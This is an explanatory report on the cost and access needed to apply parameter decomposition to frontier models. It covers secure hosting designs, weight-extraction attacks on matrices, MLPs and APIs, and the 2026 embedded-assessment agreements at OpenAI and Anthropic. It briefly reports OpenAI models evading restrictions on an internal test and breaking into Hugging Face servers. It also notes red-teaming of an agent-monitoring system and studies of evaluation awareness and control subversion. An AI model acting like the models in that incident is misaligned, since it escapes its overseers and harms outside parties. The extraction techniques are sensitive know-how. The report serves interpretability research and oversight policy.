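| Scenario | Multiple of pretraining compute | Operations | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full decomposition at the small model's ratio | 4.4 | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 3,600 |
| Full decomposition, corrected for the output layer | 8.5 | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 6,900 |
| Corrected ratio, with adversarial passes growing with depth | 50 | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 41,000 |
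| Corrected cost per token, but only 13.1 billion tokens | 0.03 | $8 \times 10^{22}$ | 24 |
| Targeted run with the CSS run's proportions | 0.3 | $8 \times 10^{23}$ | 250 |

At the small model's ratio, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need a little over four months. The actual compute needed could be far from any of these figures, since each scenario uses proportions from a single small model.

The ratio needs a correction for the output layer, which takes 55% of the operations in a forward pass because that model has a large vocabulary but is otherwise small. VPD doesn't decompose this layer, and the layer's share would be tiny in a frontier model. Removing it from both sides of the comparison raises the ratio from 4.4 to 8.5.

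If the causal-importance network were a tenth as large relative to the model, as in the CSS run, the corrected ratio would fall back to about 4.5. Bushnaq and colleagues made theirs wider than the original model and twice as deep, and they expect larger models to need larger networks. They have studied the effect of its depth on the results less closely than the effects of some other settings, so nobody knows how much of the network a full decomposition needs.

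### How many tokens?

The number of tokens makes the largest difference in the table. Keeping the ratio constant means that a decomposition always needs a quarter as many tokens as pretraining, or almost four trillion for the imagined model. There is no strong reason to assume this. Bushnaq and colleagues chose to use 13.1 billion tokens in the VPD run and did not present that number as a minimum.

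A larger model probably needs more tokens to decompose, because it has more mechanisms and many of them may matter only for rare topics. A mechanism that is important once in every ten million tokens will be important about 1,300 times in a run on 13.1 billion tokens. One that is important once in every ten billion may be important only once in the run or not at all, and its weights are likely to end up in the Δ-component or mixed into other subcomponents. A decomposition on relatively few tokens might therefore describe a frontier model's common behaviour well but miss the rare behaviour that safety researchers often care about most.

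The number of tokens per decomposed weight could not stay constant at this scale. The VPD run used about 460. At that ratio, a trillion weights would need 460 trillion tokens, 30 times the imagined model's training set.

Targeted runs depend on the same assumption. The scenario in the table uses 6% of the pretraining tokens, as the CSS run did. Someone interested in a few prompts could probably use far fewer, but narrow data lets tPD merge distinct mechanisms.

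### Depth and adversarial search

Each adversarial update needs another forward and backward pass through the decomposed model. Bushnaq and colleagues used three updates for a four-layer model and say that larger models, especially deeper ones, may need more. Growth in proportion to depth is only one possibility, but under it a 60-layer model would need 45 updates, and the adversarial search would account for almost nine tenths of all the computation. Doubling the updates in the small run to six would raise its ratio from 4.4 to 6.1.

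Three updates may already be too few. The four-layer decomposition failed when the search used many more steps, so a stricter standard of mechanistic faithfulness could require more computation even without more layers. Cao and colleagues kept three updates when they applied VPD to single matrices in deeper models, and got scores close to chance on the two largest models. More updates might have helped, but they suspect that the training signal from the final output was too weak, in which case extra computation would not solve the problem.

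### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed but not the memory. With the same proportions as the small run, decomposing a trillion weights would require subcomponents containing 4.3 trillion numbers and a causal-importance network with 19 trillion weights. Training these would take about 370 terabytes of memory, not counting activations or adversarial sources. APD would need a million terabytes just to store 250,000 components.

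The compute estimates also depend on the assumption that the causal-importance network's compute scales with the 30 billion weights used on each token. But VPD's network scores every subcomponent at every position. If a network with 19 trillion weights had to run in full on every token, it alone would use about 160 times as much compute as pretraining. A sensible design would presumably score only the experts that a token reaches, but none of the decompositions listed above includes a mixture-of-experts model.

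Braun and colleagues suggested decomposing one layer at a time, as researchers do with transcoders. This could reduce peak memory, but a run on one layer would not test ablations in several layers together and would still require backpropagating gradients from the final output.

Experts also make ablations harder to test. Removing a subcomponent in an early layer can slightly change a token's vector and route it to a different expert, which makes the output jump. VPD searches for damaging masks by following gradients, which don't reflect such jumps. In the imagined model, each expert also processes only about 3% of the text on average, so its subcomponents would have less data to learn from than those in a layer that processes every token.

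### Tuning runs and missing data

None of the estimates includes failed attempts, although VPD usually needs extensive tuning on a new model. Bushnaq and colleagues list ten VPD runs on the four-layer model besides the main one, with different random starting values, numbers of subcomponents or losses. If each used as much compute as the main run, the 11 runs together used almost 50 times as much as training the model. That is feasible when one run takes 11 days on one GPU. With a frontier model, researchers would have to tune the settings on small models or short runs and hope that they also work for the full run.

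On larger models, Cao and colleagues found that VPD's penalty on importances was often too weak or too strong, which left components active far too often or hardly ever. Adjusting the penalty automatically during training did not change their conclusions about VPD.

More computing power can't make up for missing training data. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their model on the dataset they had trained it on. An outsider studying a closed model usually lacks its training data, and public text may not activate mechanisms that the model learned from private documents or from later training as an assistant. tPD has the same problem, because its second data stream is supposed to be a sample of the original training data. If that sample lacks some kind of text, nothing prevents the subcomponents from interfering with the mechanisms that process it.

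Substitute training data may still be good enough for many purposes. Cao and colleagues used the Pile for both Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which other companies had trained on their own data. ASPD produced interpretable components in both, so substitute data alone does not explain why VPD did so badly on these models.

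## Fitting components without handing over the weights

Parameter decomposition has to compute with the weights, but the person who wants the result doesn't have to hold a copy. A developer could run every VPD step on its own machines for an outsider who never receives the weights, much as developers already do with hosted fine-tuning. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service, similarly separates using a model from holding its weights. Its developers say it lets researchers modify how a remote model runs "without taking custody of the underlying model".

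An outsider can sometimes calculate the weights from the host's replies, even if the files never leave the host's machines. A workable design has to support VPD's operations while returning too little information for anyone to reconstruct the weights.

### Masking a matrix without seeing it

Suppose a host lets outsiders read and overwrite activations. This seems too little for VPD, which masks pieces of a matrix that the outsider has never seen. But the output of a masked matrix depends on the original weights only through the matrix's ordinary output $Wx$:

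$$W'x = m_\Delta\, Wx + \sum_c (m_c - m_\Delta)\, U_c (V_c \cdot x)$$

The host computes $Wx$, and the outsider, who holds the subcomponents, computes the rest. For the input $(1, -1)$, the small layer with rows $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ gives $(2, -2)$ before the ReLU. Suppose its first column is the only subcomponent, so that $U = (3, 1)$ and $V = (1, 0)$. If this subcomponent has a mask of 0.5 and the Δ-component is left whole, the outsider subtracts half of $(3, 1)$ and sends back $(0.5, -2.5)$, the same result as applying the masked matrix to the input.

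The backward pass can work in a similar way if the host returns the gradient of the error with respect to each matrix's output. The penalty on the Δ-component can also be estimated without access to the matrix. The host would only have to multiply $W$ by random vectors $x$ and return the products. If the entries of $x$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of $\Delta x$ averages to the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$.

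In principle, then, an activation interface with gradients could support a whole VPD run, but the traffic would be enormous. The inputs to the four-layer model's matrices take up 3.6 gigabytes per batch at four bytes per number. At 60 megabytes per second, sending them once per step would add a minute to each step, or 280 days to the full run. Masked runs would add much more traffic, because the outsider's edits in one layer change the inputs to the next, so data would have to travel back and forth throughout the model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, tested Petals, a system that works this way, over a network of about that speed. Petals was much slower at editing activations than a system that made the edits on the server.

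A more basic problem is that this setup leaks the weights. The outsider receives both $x$ and $Wx$ for every token, and can solve for $W$ with enough such pairs. The model's widest matrices require 3,072 pairs, and one VPD batch has 32,768 tokens, so someone who began the run without the weights could probably calculate most of them after the first step.

### Adapters and remote code

A hosted training interface avoids the traffic by keeping the trained parameters on the server. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers one called Tinker, which trains LoRA adapters on open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama. An adapter resembles a group of subcomponents because it adds a low-rank matrix to $W$, and scaling a subcomponent by a mask $m$ is equivalent to adding the rank-one matrix $-(1-m)\,UV^\top$.

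Tinker's customers can write their own loss functions without sending the code to the server. According to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*, the host first returns the log-probabilities of chosen tokens. The customer's computer calculates how fast the loss changes with each one, and the host uses these slopes in a second pass. For example, if the loss is the square of a log-probability that currently equals −2, the slope is −4. The host can then use −4 times the log-probability as its loss and get the right gradient for the adapter. The extra forward pass increases computation by half.

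This still falls well short of what VPD needs. The customer's loss depends only on log-probabilities, and the documentation describes no way to set separate masks at each token, run an importance network on the activations or compare an adapter with the matrix it modifies. A host could add these functions as a ready-made decomposition job. The customer would choose the data and settings, and the host would know in advance what kinds of numbers the job returns. But the host could not let the customer download the finished subcomponents like an ordinary adapter, because VPD trains them to add up to the model's weights.

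Running the researcher's own code on the host's machines is more flexible. NNsight, the programming interface for NDIF, turns the researcher's code into a graph of operations. The server runs these operations between the model's steps and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a fixed value, which makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that the code can also compute gradients, update weights and contain whole training loops. That covers everything VPD does. However, many researchers share one copy of a model for short experiments, and a decomposition would occupy the hardware for far longer.

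NDIF gives each experiment a copy of the model's parameters so that experiments can't interfere with each other. Its models are open-weight, so a researcher who saves that copy exposes no secret. The host of a closed model would have to check every value that leaves its servers, because one line of code could save a weight matrix. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt their system and keep their parameters secret, but they demonstrated the system only on open models.

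Reading the code isn't a complete safeguard, since a program can hide weights in harmless-looking results. A reported loss of 2.713113 could contain the small layer's four weights, 3, 1, 1 and 3, in its last digits. Limiting the total amount of output is more reliable. A thousand four-digit numbers can hold at most about 13,300 bits, enough for about 830 16-bit weights, while the four-layer model has 28 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices alone.

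### Sealed hardware and supervised rooms

Confidential computing would let both sides agree on the code beforehand. The processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's operator can't read them. It also issues a signed statement of which program is running. A developer could release the decryption key for its weights only to a decomposition program that both sides had approved, and the researcher would have evidence that the host ran that program unaltered. The developer would still have to make sure the program's output didn't reveal the weights.

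Purely cryptographic methods, which compute on encrypted numbers, are much slower. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* that the nonlinear layers account for 75% to 90% of the delay when a transformer runs under encryption. Some systems therefore reveal the activations to the client, who computes these layers without encryption. This makes the systems tens of times faster but exposes the weights to attack.

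The outside researcher could also work on the developer's premises, with the same tools as an employee. All of VPD's operations would be available there, and security would depend on what the researcher could take home. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities with strictly separated compartments and one-way data links. These are meant to protect models in use from hostile states, but a decomposition job could use the same separation between the machines that hold the weights and the machine that releases results.

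| Design | VPD operations it could support | What the outsider could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation interface with gradients | All, with enormous traffic | Inputs and outputs of every matrix |
| Hosted training, as in Tinker | Training of adapters on the final log-probabilities | Log-probabilities and a tuned model |
| Hosted decomposition job | All | The results the host has chosen to return |
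| Researcher's code on the host's machines | All | Any saved value that the host fails to block |
| Confidential computing | All, if the hardware is large enough | The output of the approved program |
| Work on the developer's premises | All | Notes and files that pass the developer's review |

### Solving for a matrix

The recordings that ASPD trains on are enough to solve for a weight matrix, as are those from any interface that returns enough of the matrix's inputs and outputs. A matrix $W$ with $n$ inputs requires $n$ recordings. If their input vectors are the columns of a matrix $X$ and their output vectors are the columns of $Y$, then $Y = WX$, so $W = YX^{-1}$. The inverse exists only if no input vector is a weighted sum of the others. Two texts of 512 tokens would supply enough positions for a matrix with 768 inputs, but their activations may not point in enough directions. *Stealing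 Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found that the vectors entering GPT-2 small's output matrix effectively span only 757 of their 768 dimensions. Recordings would not determine the matrix in the other 11, but this would hardly affect a copy, because the model doesn't use those dimensions either.

Rounding also limits the method. For the nearly parallel inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.01)$, the small layer gives $(3, 1)$ and $(3.01, 1.03)$. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives the second column, $(1, 3)$. If the host rounds its replies to one decimal place, the two outputs become identical and the calculated column is zero. An attacker can usually get around this by choosing inputs that differ more.

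Li and colleagues carried out this kind of attack against a defence that seemed strong. In the systems they studied, the server shuffles the activations into a new random order each time before the client sees them, and there are far too many possible orders to guess. But sending the same prompt repeatedly produces vectors that differ only in their order and in tiny random rounding errors from the encryption. Li and colleagues matched each number in one vector with the closest number in the next and got fewer than 2% of the matches wrong. They then solved for the weights. The rows and columns of the recovered matrices were in an unknown order, which doesn't matter as long as neighbouring layers use the same order.

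Li and colleagues tested the attack on Pythia-70m and GPT-2, at an estimated cost of under a dollar each. The copies were imperfect at first. The GPT-2 copy had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 47.9, compared with 21.1 for the original. After at most six minutes of fine-tuning, it fell to 21.2. They warn that recovery becomes less accurate in larger models, so these results don't show that the attack would work on a frontier model.

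### Blocks with a nonlinear function inside

A host might try to reveal only what goes into an MLP and what comes out, because the nonlinear function between its two matrices rules out simple algebra. But an outsider who can also choose the inputs can measure how the output curves. For an MLP whose first matrix has rows $w_j$ and whose nonlinear function is $\phi$, the second derivatives of output $k$ form the matrix

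$$\nabla^2 g_k(x) = \sum_j W_{2,kj}\, \phi''(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\, w_j w_j^\top$$

where $W_2$ is the second matrix and $b_j$ is a constant added to neuron $j$'s input. Each neuron contributes a rank-one matrix built from its own weights. Different outputs mix the same rank-one matrices in different proportions, which makes it possible to separate them.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, did this on small image transformers. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the first matrix's rows with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the nonlinear function. They then fitted the remaining weights and put the copied MLP back into the model. The resulting model made the same prediction as the original on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise as a defence lowered the average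 similarity, but adjusting the distance between queries raised it above 0.90 again.

Current language models often use gated MLPs, which multiply the results of two matrices. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) extended the approach to gated blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma, in some cases to only part of a block. With high-precision outputs, the median error of the copies was below 1%. At the lower precisions tested, it stayed below 5%, but no copy reproduced every stored weight.

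Shi and Fu write that working out a block's responses from a model's final outputs "remains unsolved", so customers of an ordinary API can't carry out this attack. But an activation interface that lets outsiders overwrite an MLP's input and read its output would be vulnerable, because the access that makes it useful for research would also supply those responses.

### Leaks through gradients

Gradients can reveal weights even faster. In the small layer, the gradient for the input $(1, -1)$ is the top row, $(3, 1)$, because only the first neuron is on. At $(1, 1)$ both neurons are on and the gradient is $(4, 4)$. Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives the bottom row, $(1, 3)$, so two requests reveal the whole matrix.

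*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The algorithm searches along a line for points where the gradient jumps because one neuron switches on or off. For $h$ neurons with linearly independent weight vectors, it needs a number of queries roughly proportional to $h \log h$, however many inputs the network has. Using outputs alone multiplies the number of queries by about the number of inputs.

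This algorithm doesn't extend directly to transformers, which are deeper and seldom use ReLU, but the general warning still applies. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions. It concludes that a service that returns gradients can be almost as informative to an attacker as the parameters, and that no single defence works against every attack.

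### What ordinary outputs reveal

Outsiders have extracted part of a commercial language model without internal access. The last layer multiplies a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token, so all possible lists of scores lie in a space with only a few thousand dimensions. For example, if a model scores three tokens from a vector $(a, b)$ as $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, the third score is always the sum of the first two. Someone who collects enough lists will notice that only two numbers vary independently.

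Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the output matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, for about $4 and $12 respectively. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token, so the researchers could push every token into the top five in turn. They estimated that the same attack on one version of GPT-3.5 would cost about $2,000, but did not carry it out.

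They recovered each matrix only up to a change of basis, the same ambiguity that lets $(UM)(M^{-1}V^\top)$ equal $UV^\top$. They saw no obvious way to extend this beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries (2026)* studies how to recover attention weights from outputs, but in a simplified setting with no immediate practical implications.

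OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Possible defences include adding noise to the scores, limiting how many adjustments a user can make per prompt, and forbidding requests that combine score adjustments with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports that some existing protections were insufficient and the more effective ones restricted legitimate uses or were expensive to implement.

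Developers can also monitor traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a pattern across many requests, since each query may look harmless on its own. An approved decomposition run would be hard to distinguish from an attack this way, because it also needs an unusually large number of varied queries.

### Exporting the parts

Limits on queries no longer help once a host releases the decomposition. The parts of a complete VPD decomposition sum exactly to the model's attention and MLP matrices, so anyone who has all the parts can reconstruct those matrices. Withholding the Δ-components would protect very little, since the four-layer model predicts text almost as well without them.

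The recipient would still lack the embedding matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues left out of their decomposition. The four-layer model uses this matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the end. Carlini and colleagues recovered matrices that score tokens, up to a change of basis, so someone with the exported subcomponents might only have to find the right basis, a 768 by 768 matrix. They could also train a new embedding matrix around the exported parts.

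A partial decomposition exports a working part of the model. Vigouroux and Sharkey, for example, extracted a rough CSS model. A developer would therefore have to ask what each exported group of subcomponents can do by itself. A single subcomponent reveals much less. In the four-layer model, a subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers, while the whole matrix has about 590,000 weights.

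### What could leave the host

The safest results to release are verbal labels for subcomponents, such as "responds to the eyes of emoticons", and averages, such as how often each subcomponent is important in French text or code. A host could also release test scores and attribution graphs for particular predictions. Releasing a few selected subcomponents would carry a moderate risk, depending on what they do.

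Detailed versions of the same statistics can leak more. The dot products of one token's activations with 768 independent read vectors are those activations in other coordinates, so a full record of them would expose almost as much as an activation interface. Complete tables of interaction strengths are also risky, because the dot products between two sets of vectors can determine both sets up to a change of basis, which is as much as Carlini and colleagues recovered. A careful host would release averages, round them, prune the graphs and cap the total amount of output.

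Outsiders who received only such a summary would have to trust the host on several points:

- **Robustness.** The four-layer decomposition looked fairly sound after 20 steps of adversarial search and broke down after 160. An outsider with only the first score could not run the longer search.
- **Completeness.** The host could leave out an embarrassing subcomponent, or a mechanism could remain in the Δ-components without anyone noticing.
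- **Labels.** A label based on the host's examples might be wrong for other texts, and the outsider could not try any.
- **Identity.** The host might have decomposed a different version of the model from the one it offers to the public.

The host could restore some of these checks by running tests for the outsider. It could first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished decomposition, so that later changes could be detected. The outsider would then choose new texts, masks and a number of search steps, and the host would return the KL divergence. A dishonest host could still invent the result, unless confidential hardware signed it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* suggests a partial check that the decomposed model is the public one. The space in which a model's scores lie can serve as its signature, so an outsider could compare the two models' signatures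 if the API reveals enough about the scores.

Most of this appears to be untested. The published decompositions used models that the researchers had trained themselves or whose weights anyone can download. Those papers report no run on a closed model, through a remote interface or inside confidential hardware. The extraction attacks did not use importance statistics or attribution graphs, so nobody knows how much these reveal in practice. A small open model would be enough for a first experiment. One team could decompose it remotely, and another could try to rebuild the weights from the released results and compare them with the originals.

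## The access frontier developers gave outsiders by late 2026

Until 2026, most outsiders who evaluated frontier models tested them through an API, sending prompts and reading the answers. Parameter decomposition needs much more: the weights, gradients, forward passes with masked matrices, text like the model's training data, and a lot of computing power. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few outside researchers work inside the company, which could in principle provide all of this without the weights leaving the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators about the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work.

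The first embedded assessments were small. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That summer, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

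Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The company's protocols include a secure on-site environment, a process for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

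Apollo Research's pilot is the longest of those with a published length. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will check whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

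METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which the company trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR chooses its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour.

Transluce will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, starting in early December, to review the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to employee-level access, and plans a broader assessment in early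 2027.

Goodfire's role is the most relevant to parameter decomposition. OpenAI says Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyse "model internals", with the aim of monitoring and debugging training runs and improving alignment (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

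The word "weights" does not appear in Transluce's terms or in the OpenAI and Apollo terms that Mowshowitz quotes, and neither does "gradients" or "parameter decomposition". The terms do offer several related things:

| Assessor | Models | Data | Tools and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints | Relevant training data, test results, monitoring records | Tools and compute for independent tests |
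| Goodfire | "Model internals" | Whatever the assessment needs, under OpenAI's general terms | Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Sampling from the checkpoints of one training run | Records of the model's attempts in training and testing | Resources to be agreed |
| Transluce | A handful of models | Selected tests and many transcripts | Some of its own tools, with compute at OpenAI's expense |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training, so access to checkpoints could mean access to the weights, but it could also mean much less. METR's agreement mentions "sampling" checkpoints, which normally means giving them prompts and collecting the answers, and an assessor can do this without seeing the weights.

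"Model internals" is also ambiguous, since it could mean activations, weights or both. Activations seem the more likely starting point, because Goodfire used them in its earlier work on a trillion-parameter model. But several of the researchers who invented parameter decomposition work at Goodfire, so OpenAI would already have a suitable partner on site if it wanted to try the method on a closed frontier model.

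Access to data looks more promising. OpenAI's general terms include training and evaluation data, and both VPD and tPD need a sample of the original training data. Apollo's terms limit access to "relevant" data, which may be too narrow for a full decomposition but enough for a targeted one.

The terms don't specify amounts of compute. A decomposition needs far more than tests that use prompts. By extrapolation from the CSS run, a comparable targeted run on a model with a trillion weights would occupy about 750 GPUs for all of Apollo's four months, or about 2,200 GPUs for Transluce's six weeks. A short pilot could more realistically decompose a single matrix, or the weights behind a few prompts.

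### What assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask each assessor to remove confidential information from its report. Apollo's terms don't allow redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

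Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before they become public, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

These rules would probably prevent an assessor from publishing a full decomposition, but they might allow robustness scores or descriptions of a few subcomponents. Under Transluce's terms, even those results would have to come from a released model. Apollo's right to explain what it could not assess would be valuable here, because readers could otherwise mistake a decomposition of one layer for a search of the whole model.

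### Goodfire's independence

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand the security breaches. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another role. Goodfire has financial backing from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

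Goodfire turned down a sale, which is some evidence of independence, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a company that might become its owner or a major customer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's pilot looks a lot like contract work. That would matter little if Goodfire were only helping OpenAI's researchers debug their training runs, but more if the public had to rely on Goodfire's account of what a closed model contains, because outsiders could not rerun the decomposition to check for missing mechanisms. Transluce, by contrast, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from compute, equipment and workspace.

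The talks are weak evidence that OpenAI is interested in parameter decomposition. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata thinks researchers can mostly do without decompositions.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

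Anthropic has given METR broader access than OpenAI's pilots provide. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to bank examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights.

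Even giving assessors the same access as employees may not be enough for parameter decomposition, because access varies among employees. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching assessors with employees who do similar risk assessments or with senior alignment researchers. If those employees study a model by giving it tasks and reading its reasoning, an assessor with equal access can do the same. To run VPD, an assessor would need the access of an interpretability researcher who can run new code on the weights and reserve many GPUs for weeks.

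Charnock and colleagues mention weights as an example of a sensitive asset whose protection assessors might examine. An assessor checking whether anyone could steal the weights would not necessarily need to compute with them.

### The argument over deeper access

Researchers were asking for access to the inside of models well before the 2026 pilots. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguished white-box access, which covers a model's weights, activations and gradients, from outside-the-box access, which includes training data, code, documents and internal test results. They argued that auditors with both can examine a system much more thoroughly than those who see only its answers. Apollo Research, which took part in that work, explains in *All Science Papers* that looking inside a model to understand its decisions gives greater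 confidence in claims about its safety.

By this classification, the new agreements are strongest on outside-the-box access. Assessors can see internal records and tests, and can query models that the public can't use. Only Goodfire's pilot clearly includes work on a model's internals.

In September 2026, before it announced its own pilot, Apollo Research made a further case for access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*. It argued that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo also pointed to evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

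Evaluation awareness is the best reason on this list to examine weights. A mechanism that changes a model's behaviour during tests must be in its weights, even if it never appears in the model's output. A decomposition could still miss the mechanism if researchers used only inputs that don't activate it. Access to records of real internal use would help, because assessors could then include inputs that the model did not treat as tests.

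Developers have several reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site assessors may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. Their findings could expose a company to lawsuits or damage its reputation, and hosting assessors takes up engineers' time. The proposed remedies include supervising the assessors, separating them physically from unrelated work, restricting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor.

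Charnock and colleagues also argue that on-site work can be more secure than remote work, because the developer controls the room and the equipment. This security matters more for parameter decomposition than for most methods, since a leak of its full results would expose the weights themselves. But a decomposition would also tie up far more hardware than interviews and tests do, which strengthens the objection about cost.

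Critics of the OpenAI pilots complain mainly that assessors have too little contact with the company's staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

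Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors credible, but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz thinks that may be true but notes that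 Altman's earlier promise was much stronger.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed an AI safety pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the change could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Meeting the critics' demands would not be enough for parameter decomposition. Access to Slack and to every employee would help assessors learn what to look for, but they would still need permission to run code on the weights. A team with that permission and enough GPUs could run a decomposition without reading Slack messages. Anyone who wants outsiders to use this method would have to ask for the specific technical access it requires, because a promise of employee-like access might not include it.

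### Open-weight models as another route

Researchers can decompose an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Once they have downloaded the weights, they can compute any gradient, mask any matrix and keep all the results. Leaking the weights is not a concern either, because they are already public.

Compute and memory are then the main practical limits. By extrapolation, decomposing a model with a trillion weights could take thousands of GPU-years. Most universities couldn't provide that much compute, and probably neither could most companies that would be willing to publish the results.

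Decomposing smaller models looks feasible. If the same proportions held and 13.1 billion tokens of text were enough, a model with eight billion weights would take roughly six GPU-years and at least three terabytes of memory, so a hundred GPUs could finish in a little over three weeks. But VPD scored close to chance on a single matrix from Qwen-3-8B, so at this size the method's quality may be a bigger obstacle than the computing resources it needs.

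Decomposing a large open model could show whether the method works at that scale, which a developer would presumably want to know before giving outsiders access to its weights and several hundred GPUs. Decomposing the open model doesn't reveal the parts of a closed one, since the two have different weights.

### What checkpoints and training data add

Many open-weight releases contain only the finished model. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, publishes much more about its Olmo models, and Goodfire has used this material to trace unwanted behaviour to its source. According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Ai2 had released the pairs, the intermediate checkpoints, the training recipes and the tests it used to measure the model's abilities.

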